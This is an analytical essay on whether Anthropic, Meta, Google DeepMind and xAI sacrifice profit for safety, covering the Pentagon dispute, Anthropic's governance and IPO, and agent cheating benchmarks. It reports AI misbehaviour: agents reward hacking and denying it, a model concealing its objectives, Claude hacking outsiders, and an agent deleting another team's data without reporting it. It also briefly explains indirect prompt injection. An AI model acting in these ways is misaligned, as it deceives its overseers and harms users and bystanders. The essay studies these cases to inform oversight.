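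Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. A committee of the British House of Commons asked why. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that the material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". She refused to give it to the committee, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The safety reason is fair, because publishing methods for faster research would speed up the race. But secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and only Anthropic and METR have seen enough to judge how much of it is needed for safety.

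## Decisions that cost Anthropic money, and the dispute over its record

Outsiders can check little of what Anthropic says about its risks, but they can see some of the times it has turned down money. In February 2026 Amodei admitted that his company struggles to balance safety with profit, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. By the end of the month, Anthropic had refused a demand from the US military and lost the federal government as a customer. By then it also had the Mythos models, but it did not put them on general sale until June. Amodei cites both decisions as evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety. His critics cite other decisions as evidence against this.

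### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. It says it had supported the armed forces since June 2024 and was the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it signed a contract with the Pentagon, worth $200 million according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). But Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets with no human involved.

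In January 2026 Pete Hegseth told his officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Hegseth heads the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

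Amodei gave his reasons in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved, and that an army of drones with no soldiers deciding whom to shoot raises an oversight problem the country has not yet discussed. Anthropic called mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. In March it added that its two exceptions covered broad areas of use, and that operational decisions belonged to the military.

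The Pentagon told Amodei's interviewer that it had agreed to both limits in principle and wanted a deal. The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted written assurances. The two sides may have disagreed less about how the military would use Claude than about what it would commit to in writing.

The government did more than cancel a contract. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had never before publicly applied to an American company. In a post quoted by Built In, he also announced that no firm doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, two of its main business partners, because both sell to the military.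 The formal measures in March were narrower. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and demanded that defence contractors certify they did not use Claude.

The $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic, equal to little more than 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. The label could cost far more. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Such lost sales are hard to measure because many other things affect revenue, which still grew 45 percent from the second quarter to the third.

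The cost Anthropic expected in February matters more for judging its motives than the cost it eventually paid. TechInformed reports that, according to Amodei, the department had threatened both the removal and the label before Anthropic refused. The company therefore knew roughly what refusing would cost, and it had good reason to fear worse.

The dispute continues, and courts have ruled differently on the government's two parallel designations of Anthropic. A federal judge temporarily restrained the department on 26 March, as Dubach recounts in *Two Anthropics*, and in August a district court ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September, however, an appeals court panel in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude in its systems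 was a national-security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, when he wrote. If the panel's ruling stands, every lab that sells to the military will risk more than losing a contract when it refuses a use it thinks unsafe.

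### Four months without a general release

According to Amodei, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February and put them on general sale in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that until then Anthropic let only a few partners use them, all working on defense against hackers.

Anthropic's stated reason for giving defenders access to Mythos first was to let them start repairs before criminals had the same tool. Mythos could find long-hidden flaws in widely used software, and whoever gets such a model first can repair the flaws or exploit them. Repairs take time because somebody has to write each fix and millions of users have to install it.

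The head start lasts only until somebody else builds a comparable model. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. That was about eight months after February, so the delay gave defenders a useful but short advantage. The delay was also expensive for Anthropic. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Amodei wrote. A four-month delay could use up nearly all of a lead that long.

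Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples involved substantial costs, but he thinks that in several of them other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Mythos may be one of these cases, and a shortage of computing power is one possible reason. More capable models often need more chips for each answer, so a company without enough chips might have been unable to serve every customer in February, regardless of its safeguards. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. This is consistent with a shortage but doesn't show that there was one in the spring.

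Government pressure is another possible explanation for the Mythos delay. Mowshowitz cites a later episode involving Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, as proof that the government can already block a model in practice, if only in an "ad hoc fashion". That episode shows officials were willing to intervene, but not that they asked for the Mythos delay. Anthropic also had its own reasons to be careful, since it had been fighting the Department of War in court from March and being blamed for a wave of hacking would have been very badly timed.

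These explanations are compatible, and Anthropic may have acted on all of them. Knowing when the safeguards passed their tests and when enough chips became available would help show how much of the delay each explanation accounts for. If the safeguards were ready in April and the chips in June, safety would account for only half of the delay.

The delay kept the models from ordinary customers, but a delay of this kind doesn't stop a lab from using a model for its own research. It is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's attitude to misuse by outsiders than of its willingness to slow the AI race.

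### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of Encode, had been criticising the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. On 19 October he wrote that the company's response to the criticism was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. He asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done in the previous year. Amodei answered on X two days later. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange, which can be summarised like this:

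| | Calvin's items | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing deals and chips | Deals for $500 billion of compute; a team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, and older than his call for the industry to slow down |
| AI-led research | Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks; massive use of compute to speed up AI research | The same |
| Weakened policies | The RSP without its promise to pause; a weaker compliance framework beside it | Necessary for flexibility |
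| Statements and the draft bill | A letter to Congress about hacking by Claude; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled all three better |

The most troubling error that Amodei conceded was in Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic told lawmakers that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later withdrew that account. The mistake favoured Anthropic's product, and Congress can't examine Claude's training or the company's internal records for itself. A company that asks for laws based on what it reports about its models has a particular duty to get those reports right.

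Amodei took responsibility for the errors and thanked Calvin for his scrutiny. He thought something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost daily. But he disagreed with the post's overall argument and replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had been costly to Anthropic and good for safety. He thought these "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

Several of the decisions Amodei cited restrict who can use Claude and for what. Besides the Mythos delay and the refusal to the Pentagon, they include Anthropic's policy of not selling to companies under Chinese control and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. He said biologists joke about how strict those safeguards are, and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He also said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for such weapons. The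 political items were Anthropic's part in passing SB 53, its support for export controls on chips, and his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The last two items were the company's long public reports on its models and its gift of about 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Anthropic gave up much more in some of these decisions than in others. SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, though Amodei recalls that supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company at the time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the stock gift was 846.8 million shares, which were worth about $70 billion at the price Anthropic later charged the public. But the gift doesn't limit what Anthropic builds or how fast, so the company could still take too many risks to earn its profits.

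Several of Amodei's examples concern misuse by people, not loss of control over the AI. Anthropic has shown that it will turn away a customer, restrict a feature and keep a dangerous tool from criminals. But in none of the nine items did it hold back a profitable model because it doubted the model's alignment, which is the choice its old promise to pause was about. The ban on autonomous weapons comes closest, since Amodei defended it partly by arguing that models are unpredictable.

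The race to the top requires rivals to copy Anthropic, but Dubach argues that they have less incentive to do so as Anthropic becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, a rival that copied Anthropic's refusal would have had to give up the business that Anthropic had just lost.

### How much a costly decision proves

Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 50 sincere labs, which would give up substantial profit for safety, and 50 commercial labs, which would not. If a sincere lab would make a certain decision with probability 0.8 and a commercial lab with probability 0.4, about 40 sincere labs and 20 commercial ones would make it. Seeing a lab make that decision should therefore raise an observer's estimate that the lab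 is sincere from 50 percent to about 67 percent, or 40 out of 60.

The result depends on how often a commercial lab would do the same thing. With the sincere lab's probability fixed at 0.8, it changes like this:

| Probability that a commercial lab takes the decision | Probability that the lab is sincere, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 50% |

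A decision with commercial benefits belongs near the bottom of the table, because a lab that cared only about money would often make it too. A decision in the last row is no evidence that a lab puts safety ahead of money, even if the decision does a lot of good.

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's clause probably belongs near the top. A commercial lab in its position had a contract to protect and faced a threat from a government that could hurt it in many other ways. It could have accepted the clause and hoped that the military would never use Claude in the ways it feared. If such a lab would refuse with probability 0.2, the refusal raises a probability of 50 percent to 80 percent. But refusing may also have helped Anthropic commercially, by keeping researchers who had joined because of its principles. If fear of mass resignations would have led a commercial lab to refuse half the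 time, the probability rises only to 62 percent.

The Mythos delay is weaker evidence. A commercial lab might also have waited to avoid blame for a disaster, save scarce chips, stay on good terms with officials, or get publicity from having a model too dangerous to sell. If there was a 60 percent chance that such a lab would have waited, the delay raises the probability from 50 to 57 percent. Together, the two decisions raise it from 50 to 84 percent if they are independent evidence.

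The same calculation works for Calvin's items. Suppose a sincere lab would drop its promise to pause with probability 0.4 and a commercial one with probability 0.8. Adding that decision to the other two lowers the probability that Anthropic is sincere from 84 percent to 73 percent. The computing deals barely change this probability, because a sincere lab that believed in the race to the top would almost certainly sign them, and so would a commercial one. They matter more to whether the strategy makes the world safer even if Anthropic follows it in good faith.

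All of these probabilities are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. The method is most useful for showing the limits of a list of examples. If each of Amodei's nine decisions doubled the odds, an observer who started at 50 percent would end at 99.8 percent. Nobody should be that confident, because Amodei chose the examples himself and some have a common cause. For instance, a wish to be trusted in Washington could explain the essay, the public reports and the support for export controls. Calvin chose his examples too, so a fairer test would take every important decision Anthropic made in the year, including those that neither man mentioned.

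### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic prepared to list its shares, it had to tell buyers what might reduce their returns, including its own principles. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must weigh that purpose against profit and also consider the people affected by the company's actions, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In June, Axios had suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of these obligations.

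Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as an admission that Anthropic does not fully maximise its profits, but he thinks it understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes from it that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. An investor could reasonably expect more decisions like the two of early 2026, in which Anthropic gave up some customers or some months of sales, but not a unilateral pause.

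Some of the warnings are still striking. Anthropic said its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. The public would bear any losses that neither insurers nor the company could pay for, which is the problem Gan calls the hazard externality.

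### What the public benefit status and the Trust can enforce

Public benefit status mainly protects directors who choose to put the mission first. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer. The protection matters most when somebody wants to buy a company, because American courts seldom overrule directors' everyday business decisions. An ordinary company could therefore also have refused the Pentagon or delayed Mythos.

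The status does much less to force directors to put the mission first. The experts Ortutay interviewed think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, only shareholders can sue a company for neglecting its purpose. In an unlisted company they need 2 percent of the shares, which would have been worth about $28 billion at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. The November listing therefore made it much easier for a group of worried shareholders to sue. They would still find it hard to win, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

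The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. It holds a single special share that lets it elect most of the board and remove the directors it elects. But it has no authority over strategy or daily management, so to bring about a pause it would have to appoint directors who would order one. Four of its five seats were filled in October. The trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

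The founders have more power in most other matters. The seven jointly hold another special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, which they keep even if they give away nearly all their stock. Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9 percent, and Anthropic warned them that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share is voted the way the public votes. The share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

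Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's founders and staff could win through a formal process. The Trust can therefore check the founders only as long as the employees don't side with them. The employees might not side with them in a scandal, but they are more likely to in a dispute over a pause, because a pause would reduce the value of shares that many of them own.

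### What the listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November at an offer price of $83. The founders have enough votes to stop impatient investors from replacing the board or forcing a release, so the founders couldn't blame a shareholder vote if they decided against a pause.

Each computing deal Anthropic signs makes a later pause more expensive, because a lab that pauses still owes rent for its chips while its sales stall. Anthropic has $800 billion in computing commitments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale held alongside it, and Mowshowitz reports that it already had $131 billion on hand. Together that is $248 billion, less than a third of the commitments, so most of the money has to come from future revenue or further borrowing. The added expense of pausing is a better objection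 to the deals than the one Amodei answered when he called them ordinary business.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers now stand to gain from its growth in more than one way. The chip maker Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. On 20 November, Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Google paid about $10 billion for shares, and in exchange the further financing Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. These companies can't outvote the founders either, but Anthropic depends on them for chips and credit.

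In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. No such test has taken place yet. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei said on 25 November that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, both to limit job losses and to restrain AI's ability to develop stronger systems by itself. Anthropic's shares dipped below their offer price that day. Few chief executives would talk about selling less that week, though Amodei named no Anthropic product.

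## Google, Meta and xAI: whether the market already rewards safety

Amodei defends Anthropic's record by listing customers and months of sales that the company gave up for safety. Mark Zuckerberg thinks labs seldom have to choose between safety and sales, because an AI product that ignores its users or hurts people is a bad product and will also hurt the company that sells it. Google DeepMind and xAI are useful for testing this view because their founders worried about AI long before they had AI products to sell, and both companies now compete for customers.

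### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg made his case online in mid-September 2026, while other lab leaders were calling for a slowdown. His case is mainly about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking a table or writing software with little supervision. Kanchwala's *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities* reports Zuckerberg's argument that people will resist agents that don't act as they intend, so a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. A lab whose model causes harm also faces heavy liability, which gives it a reason to prevent misuse. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that he considers these commercial and legal incentives already powerful. On this view, each lab can make its systems safe for its own benefit, without waiting for the others.

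This argument depends on customers finding out when a lab skips precautions and abandoning its product. In the two-lab example, a lab with a careful rival gains by racing unless the chance of this is at least about 40 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, racing earns 8, compared with 5 for being careful.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from the month before, Zuckerberg wrote that he didn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. One answer, as in the two-lab example, is that even a frightened leader can do worse by stopping alone.

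Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month as Zuckerberg's post, warning that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Like Zuckerberg's argument, Anthropic's race to the top depends on customers and recruits preferring the safer lab, but Amodei doubts that this preference is now strong enough. Many people inside the labs doubt it too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. The accompanying comments include some from Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg had made chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab a year earlier.

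### The Muse delay

Zuckerberg's best evidence is Meta's delay of Muse, its personal agent. Meta released Muse in September 2026, several months late, because it wanted stronger safety and security measures. He pointed out that Meta did this without first asking other labs to do the same.

*扎克伯格谈Muse*, 龙's Chinese-language account of an interview Zuckerberg gave that month, describes some of those measures. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in Meta's data centres, with the user's data encrypted. A separate module holds passwords, which the agent can use but not read. A second agent, Sentinel, watches the data going in and out, blocks anything that looks abnormal or risky, and asks the user for permission. Meta also wanted Muse to be discreet. For example, an agent that knows its user is pregnant should tell a restaurant only what the booking requires.

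Almost all of these measures protect the person using Muse, as we would expect from Zuckerberg's argument, because customers will pay for an agent that doesn't leak their passwords. They do much less to protect anyone else. For example, asking the user for permission doesn't stop a user who wants to do harm.

The delay probably cost Meta several months of subscriptions, at $20 or $100 a month for the better versions, but Meta kept its place in the market. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Muse rose to the top of Apple's App Store and that OpenAI released a rival product in response. A lab that cared only about money might well have waited too, since a leak of millions of users' secrets in the first week could have ruined the product. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Meta puts safety before profit. Zuckerberg claimed only that safety and profit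 seldom conflict, and this case appears to fit his claim.

The example applies less clearly to the race between labs. Meta held back a finished product to add safeguards, but the calls for a slowdown concern the training of stronger models, before customers have a product to judge. Zuckerberg responds that Meta uses most of its computing power to serve users rather than for recursive self-improvement, and he considers this one of the safer paths. But a promise to use only a certain share of computing power for building new models doesn't limit the total amount. If a lab uses 40 percent of its chips for this work and then doubles its number of chips, it can double the effort without breaking the promise. In the September interview, Zuckerberg also said that Meta was building a five-gigawatt training cluster and that enough computing power could achieve AGI by brute force.

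Meta used to make a different argument about safety. Its Llama models had open weights, and in 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them and no single actor would control them. Meanwhile, Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, was attacking the other labs' warnings. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Meta has pivoted over the past year or so, after Llama disappointed Silicon Valley, although Zuckerberg still says he favours open models. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still believes in spreading power widely, and his August essay calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety.

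The change matters for the market argument because a company can patch, monitor or withdraw an agent it runs, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Courts can also more easily hold a company responsible for a service it operates. Zuckerberg's claims about liability and adoption therefore fit Meta better in 2026 than when it gave away Llama.

In October, when new Muse models brought Meta to the frontier, Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Forlini reports the objection that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, so Zuckerberg's refusal could mean no slowdown at all. That overstates the problem in the two-lab example, where one lab's restraint halves the chance of disaster. But his refusal does put pressure on other labs not to slow down, because they would lose ground to Meta if they did.

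### Harms that customers don't see or pay for

Customers can judge how safe a product is when failures are common, but they do so very poorly when failures are rare. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, and a customer gives it 1,000 tasks a year. The customer has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure that year. With a competing agent that is ten times safer, the chance is 0.1 percent. Almost no customer could tell the two products apart from experience, but ten million customers of the first would suffer about 100,000 disasters a year between them. News of these disasters would reach other buyers, but only if somebody recognised them as disasters.

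Agents can also hide their failures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks. It found that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work.

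Users' public complaints are consistent with this. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 such reports about agents. In 1,566 of them the agent was overeager, for example by doing more than the user had asked. Only 217 involved reward hacking. People easily notice when an agent rewrites files they told it to leave alone, whereas a faked test result looks like success. About 79 percent of the incidents did negligible or minor harm. These proportions are rough because users chose what to report and a language model sorted the reports.

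Customers may also like something that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them absurdly, which is how Zuckerberg's mechanism should work. But when OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August, many users protested that they missed its warmth, and the company restored it for paying customers.

None of this covers people who aren't customers. An agent that helps its user defraud a stranger is aligned with the user's intentions, and the user has no reason to switch. Only liability gives the company a reason to protect the stranger, and a company can't lose more than it owns. In the two-lab example, racing adds 5 to a lab's expected winnings, so with *p* at 0.02 a lab stops racing only if it would lose more than 250 in a disaster. Society would lose 1,000, so a court would have good grounds to order the lab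 to pay that much. But if the lab's assets are worth only 100, its expected loss is 2, which is less than the 5 it gains by racing, so it races.

Smaller harms don't reach that ceiling, but penalties can still be too low to matter. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, paid a record $5 billion, or 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, to settle US charges that it had deceived users about privacy.

### Google DeepMind

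Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and had strong views about safety from the start. A year later, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in 2014, for a reported £400 million, the founders asked for two conditions: a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it.

Neither condition lasted. Google never named the members of the board, and the columnist Parmy Olson writes in her book *Supremacy* that the board met at SpaceX in 2015 and then lapsed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, which argued that democracies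 should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. He may sincerely have changed his mind. Either way, DeepMind's founders had kept no power to hold Google to the original terms, whereas OpenAI's board had a power it could at least try to use.

Hassabis has said that competition pushed the field in a direction he wouldn't have chosen. "If I'd had my way", he told the *Guardian* in August 2025, the technology would have stayed in the lab longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes. Earlier that year he told CBS that racing might lead some companies to cut corners, possibly on safety.

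Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google's own researchers had proposed model cards in 2018, and in 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new models. A Google product director told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already done its safety tests. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, but outside experts complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version at the end of the month.

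Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul summit commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. Calling the release experimental is a poor defence. Anybody with a Gemini subscription could use the model, so the risks were much the same as those of a launch. But late documentation doesn't prove that the tests were late or bad. Google's practice also improved. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report on the tests that its safety framework requires.

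The pace has since risen again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, dates Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November 2026, Hydrogen to 12 November and Neon to 18 November. Artificial Analysis, which compares models' performance, counted Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. It had tested Carbon in late October, when only selected users had access, so Google didn't release every model to everyone at once.

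Related models can share much of their training and testing, so Google could have released them close together without skipping anything. But the short gap leaves outsiders less time to examine each model. If the watchdog Hassabis proposed had taken its full 30 days over each one, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon would all have been under review at the same time.

### xAI

Musk warned about AI earlier and more loudly than most people who now run labs. In 2014 he compared building it to "summoning the demon". He helped found OpenAI partly because he feared DeepMind, and in a 2016 email that emerged through his lawsuit he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In March 2023 he registered xAI in Nevada, and later that month he signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months.

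That July he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. A lab in the two-lab example reasons the same way when it expects its rival to race. This reasoning doesn't show how careful the new competitor will be, and if xAI was going to join the race, it should have taken better precautions than everyone else.

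xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after an existing version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. It published no report on the new model's safety. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to verify. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside the company could see the results.

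Six weeks later, on 20 August, xAI published a model card and the final version of its safety framework, which it had promised for May. Unlike some companies, xAI sets actual limits, including one on lying. It requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Grok 4 passed with 43 percent. A limit this loose is unlikely ever to delay a release.

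At the launch, Musk asked whether superhuman AI would be good for humanity. He said it most likely would be, but that if not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

What happened with Grok the following winter bears directly on Zuckerberg's argument. Users discovered that it would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them, and they made such images in enormous numbers. The people in the photographs were not the customers, who were getting what they asked for, so xAI faced no market pressure from customers to stop. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. xAI then restricted the feature. Legal pressure worked within weeks, as Zuckerberg would expect, but the harm was visible and easy to trace to one product.

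Musk has sometimes supported rules that would bind his own company. He backed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, and in September 2026 he supported pacing. This is consistent with the letter he signed in 2023 and with his view that a lab can't usefully stop alone. Supporting a joint slowdown also required little of him, because it binds nobody until the others agree, and a lab that trails the leaders could use the time to catch up.

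### How often agents cheat

If customers reward alignment, products on sale should by now be fairly well aligned, or at least the badly aligned ones should be disappearing. In December 2026 Gray Swan published figures that roughly test this. For the reward-hacking part of its tracker, it gave 20 models ordinary tasks in which an agent could cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

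In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The person who asked saw only the extra space, and the team using the file had never chosen the product.

These are some of the rates:

| Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
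| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the makers of the open-weight models near the bottom. Neither article gives a rate for Meta.

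The ranking of the top models is uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it might be level with the best OpenAI models or with Gemini 4 Neon. But an error of that size could not explain the gap between 4 and 50 percent.

Gray Swan, which ranks OpenAI's models first, has a conflict of interest. Its co-founder and chief technical adviser, Kolter, is also a director of OpenAI and chairs the safety and security committee that can block its releases. OpenAI disclosed his role at Gray Swan when he joined its board, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) confirms that he still chaired the committee in September. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on such conflicts, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. It publishes its data but keeps the test items secret so that labs can't train on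 them. This is good practice, but it means outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

Taken at face value, the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent counts against the strong form of Zuckerberg's argument. Google and xAI each sell an agent that cheats in more than half of these runs, even though they have had the same commercial and legal incentives as everyone else. The lowest rates show that a lab can do far better with existing methods, but competition had not yet forced the others to do so.

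Competition may still be able to reward safety. Before the tracker appeared on 1 December, buyers had little independent information for comparing models, and they can't penalise companies for problems they don't know about. Cheating rates are also falling. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0 to 19.5 percent, cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customer pressure could explain this, but so could better research or, in Google's case, the comparison with a Flash model, which is one of its cheap and fast ones. The companies with the lowest rates also make some of the most capable models, and their leaders talk the most about danger, so the ranking can't separate the effect of the market from that of the leaders' priorities.

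The figures are even weaker evidence of which company is safest overall. Scores vary as much among Google's own models as between almost any two companies, so a buyer learns more from the model's name than from the company's. The ranking also differs on other tests. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of an agent. In July, agents from OpenAI, which leads the cheating table, broke into Hugging Face.

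Cheating rates also depend heavily on test conditions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises. The models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs with ordinary instructions, and in 8.5 percent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, though four models cheated more under stricter instructions. A customer who writes careful instructions might therefore see far less cheating than Gray Swan did, and one who gives an agent an impossible deadline might see more.

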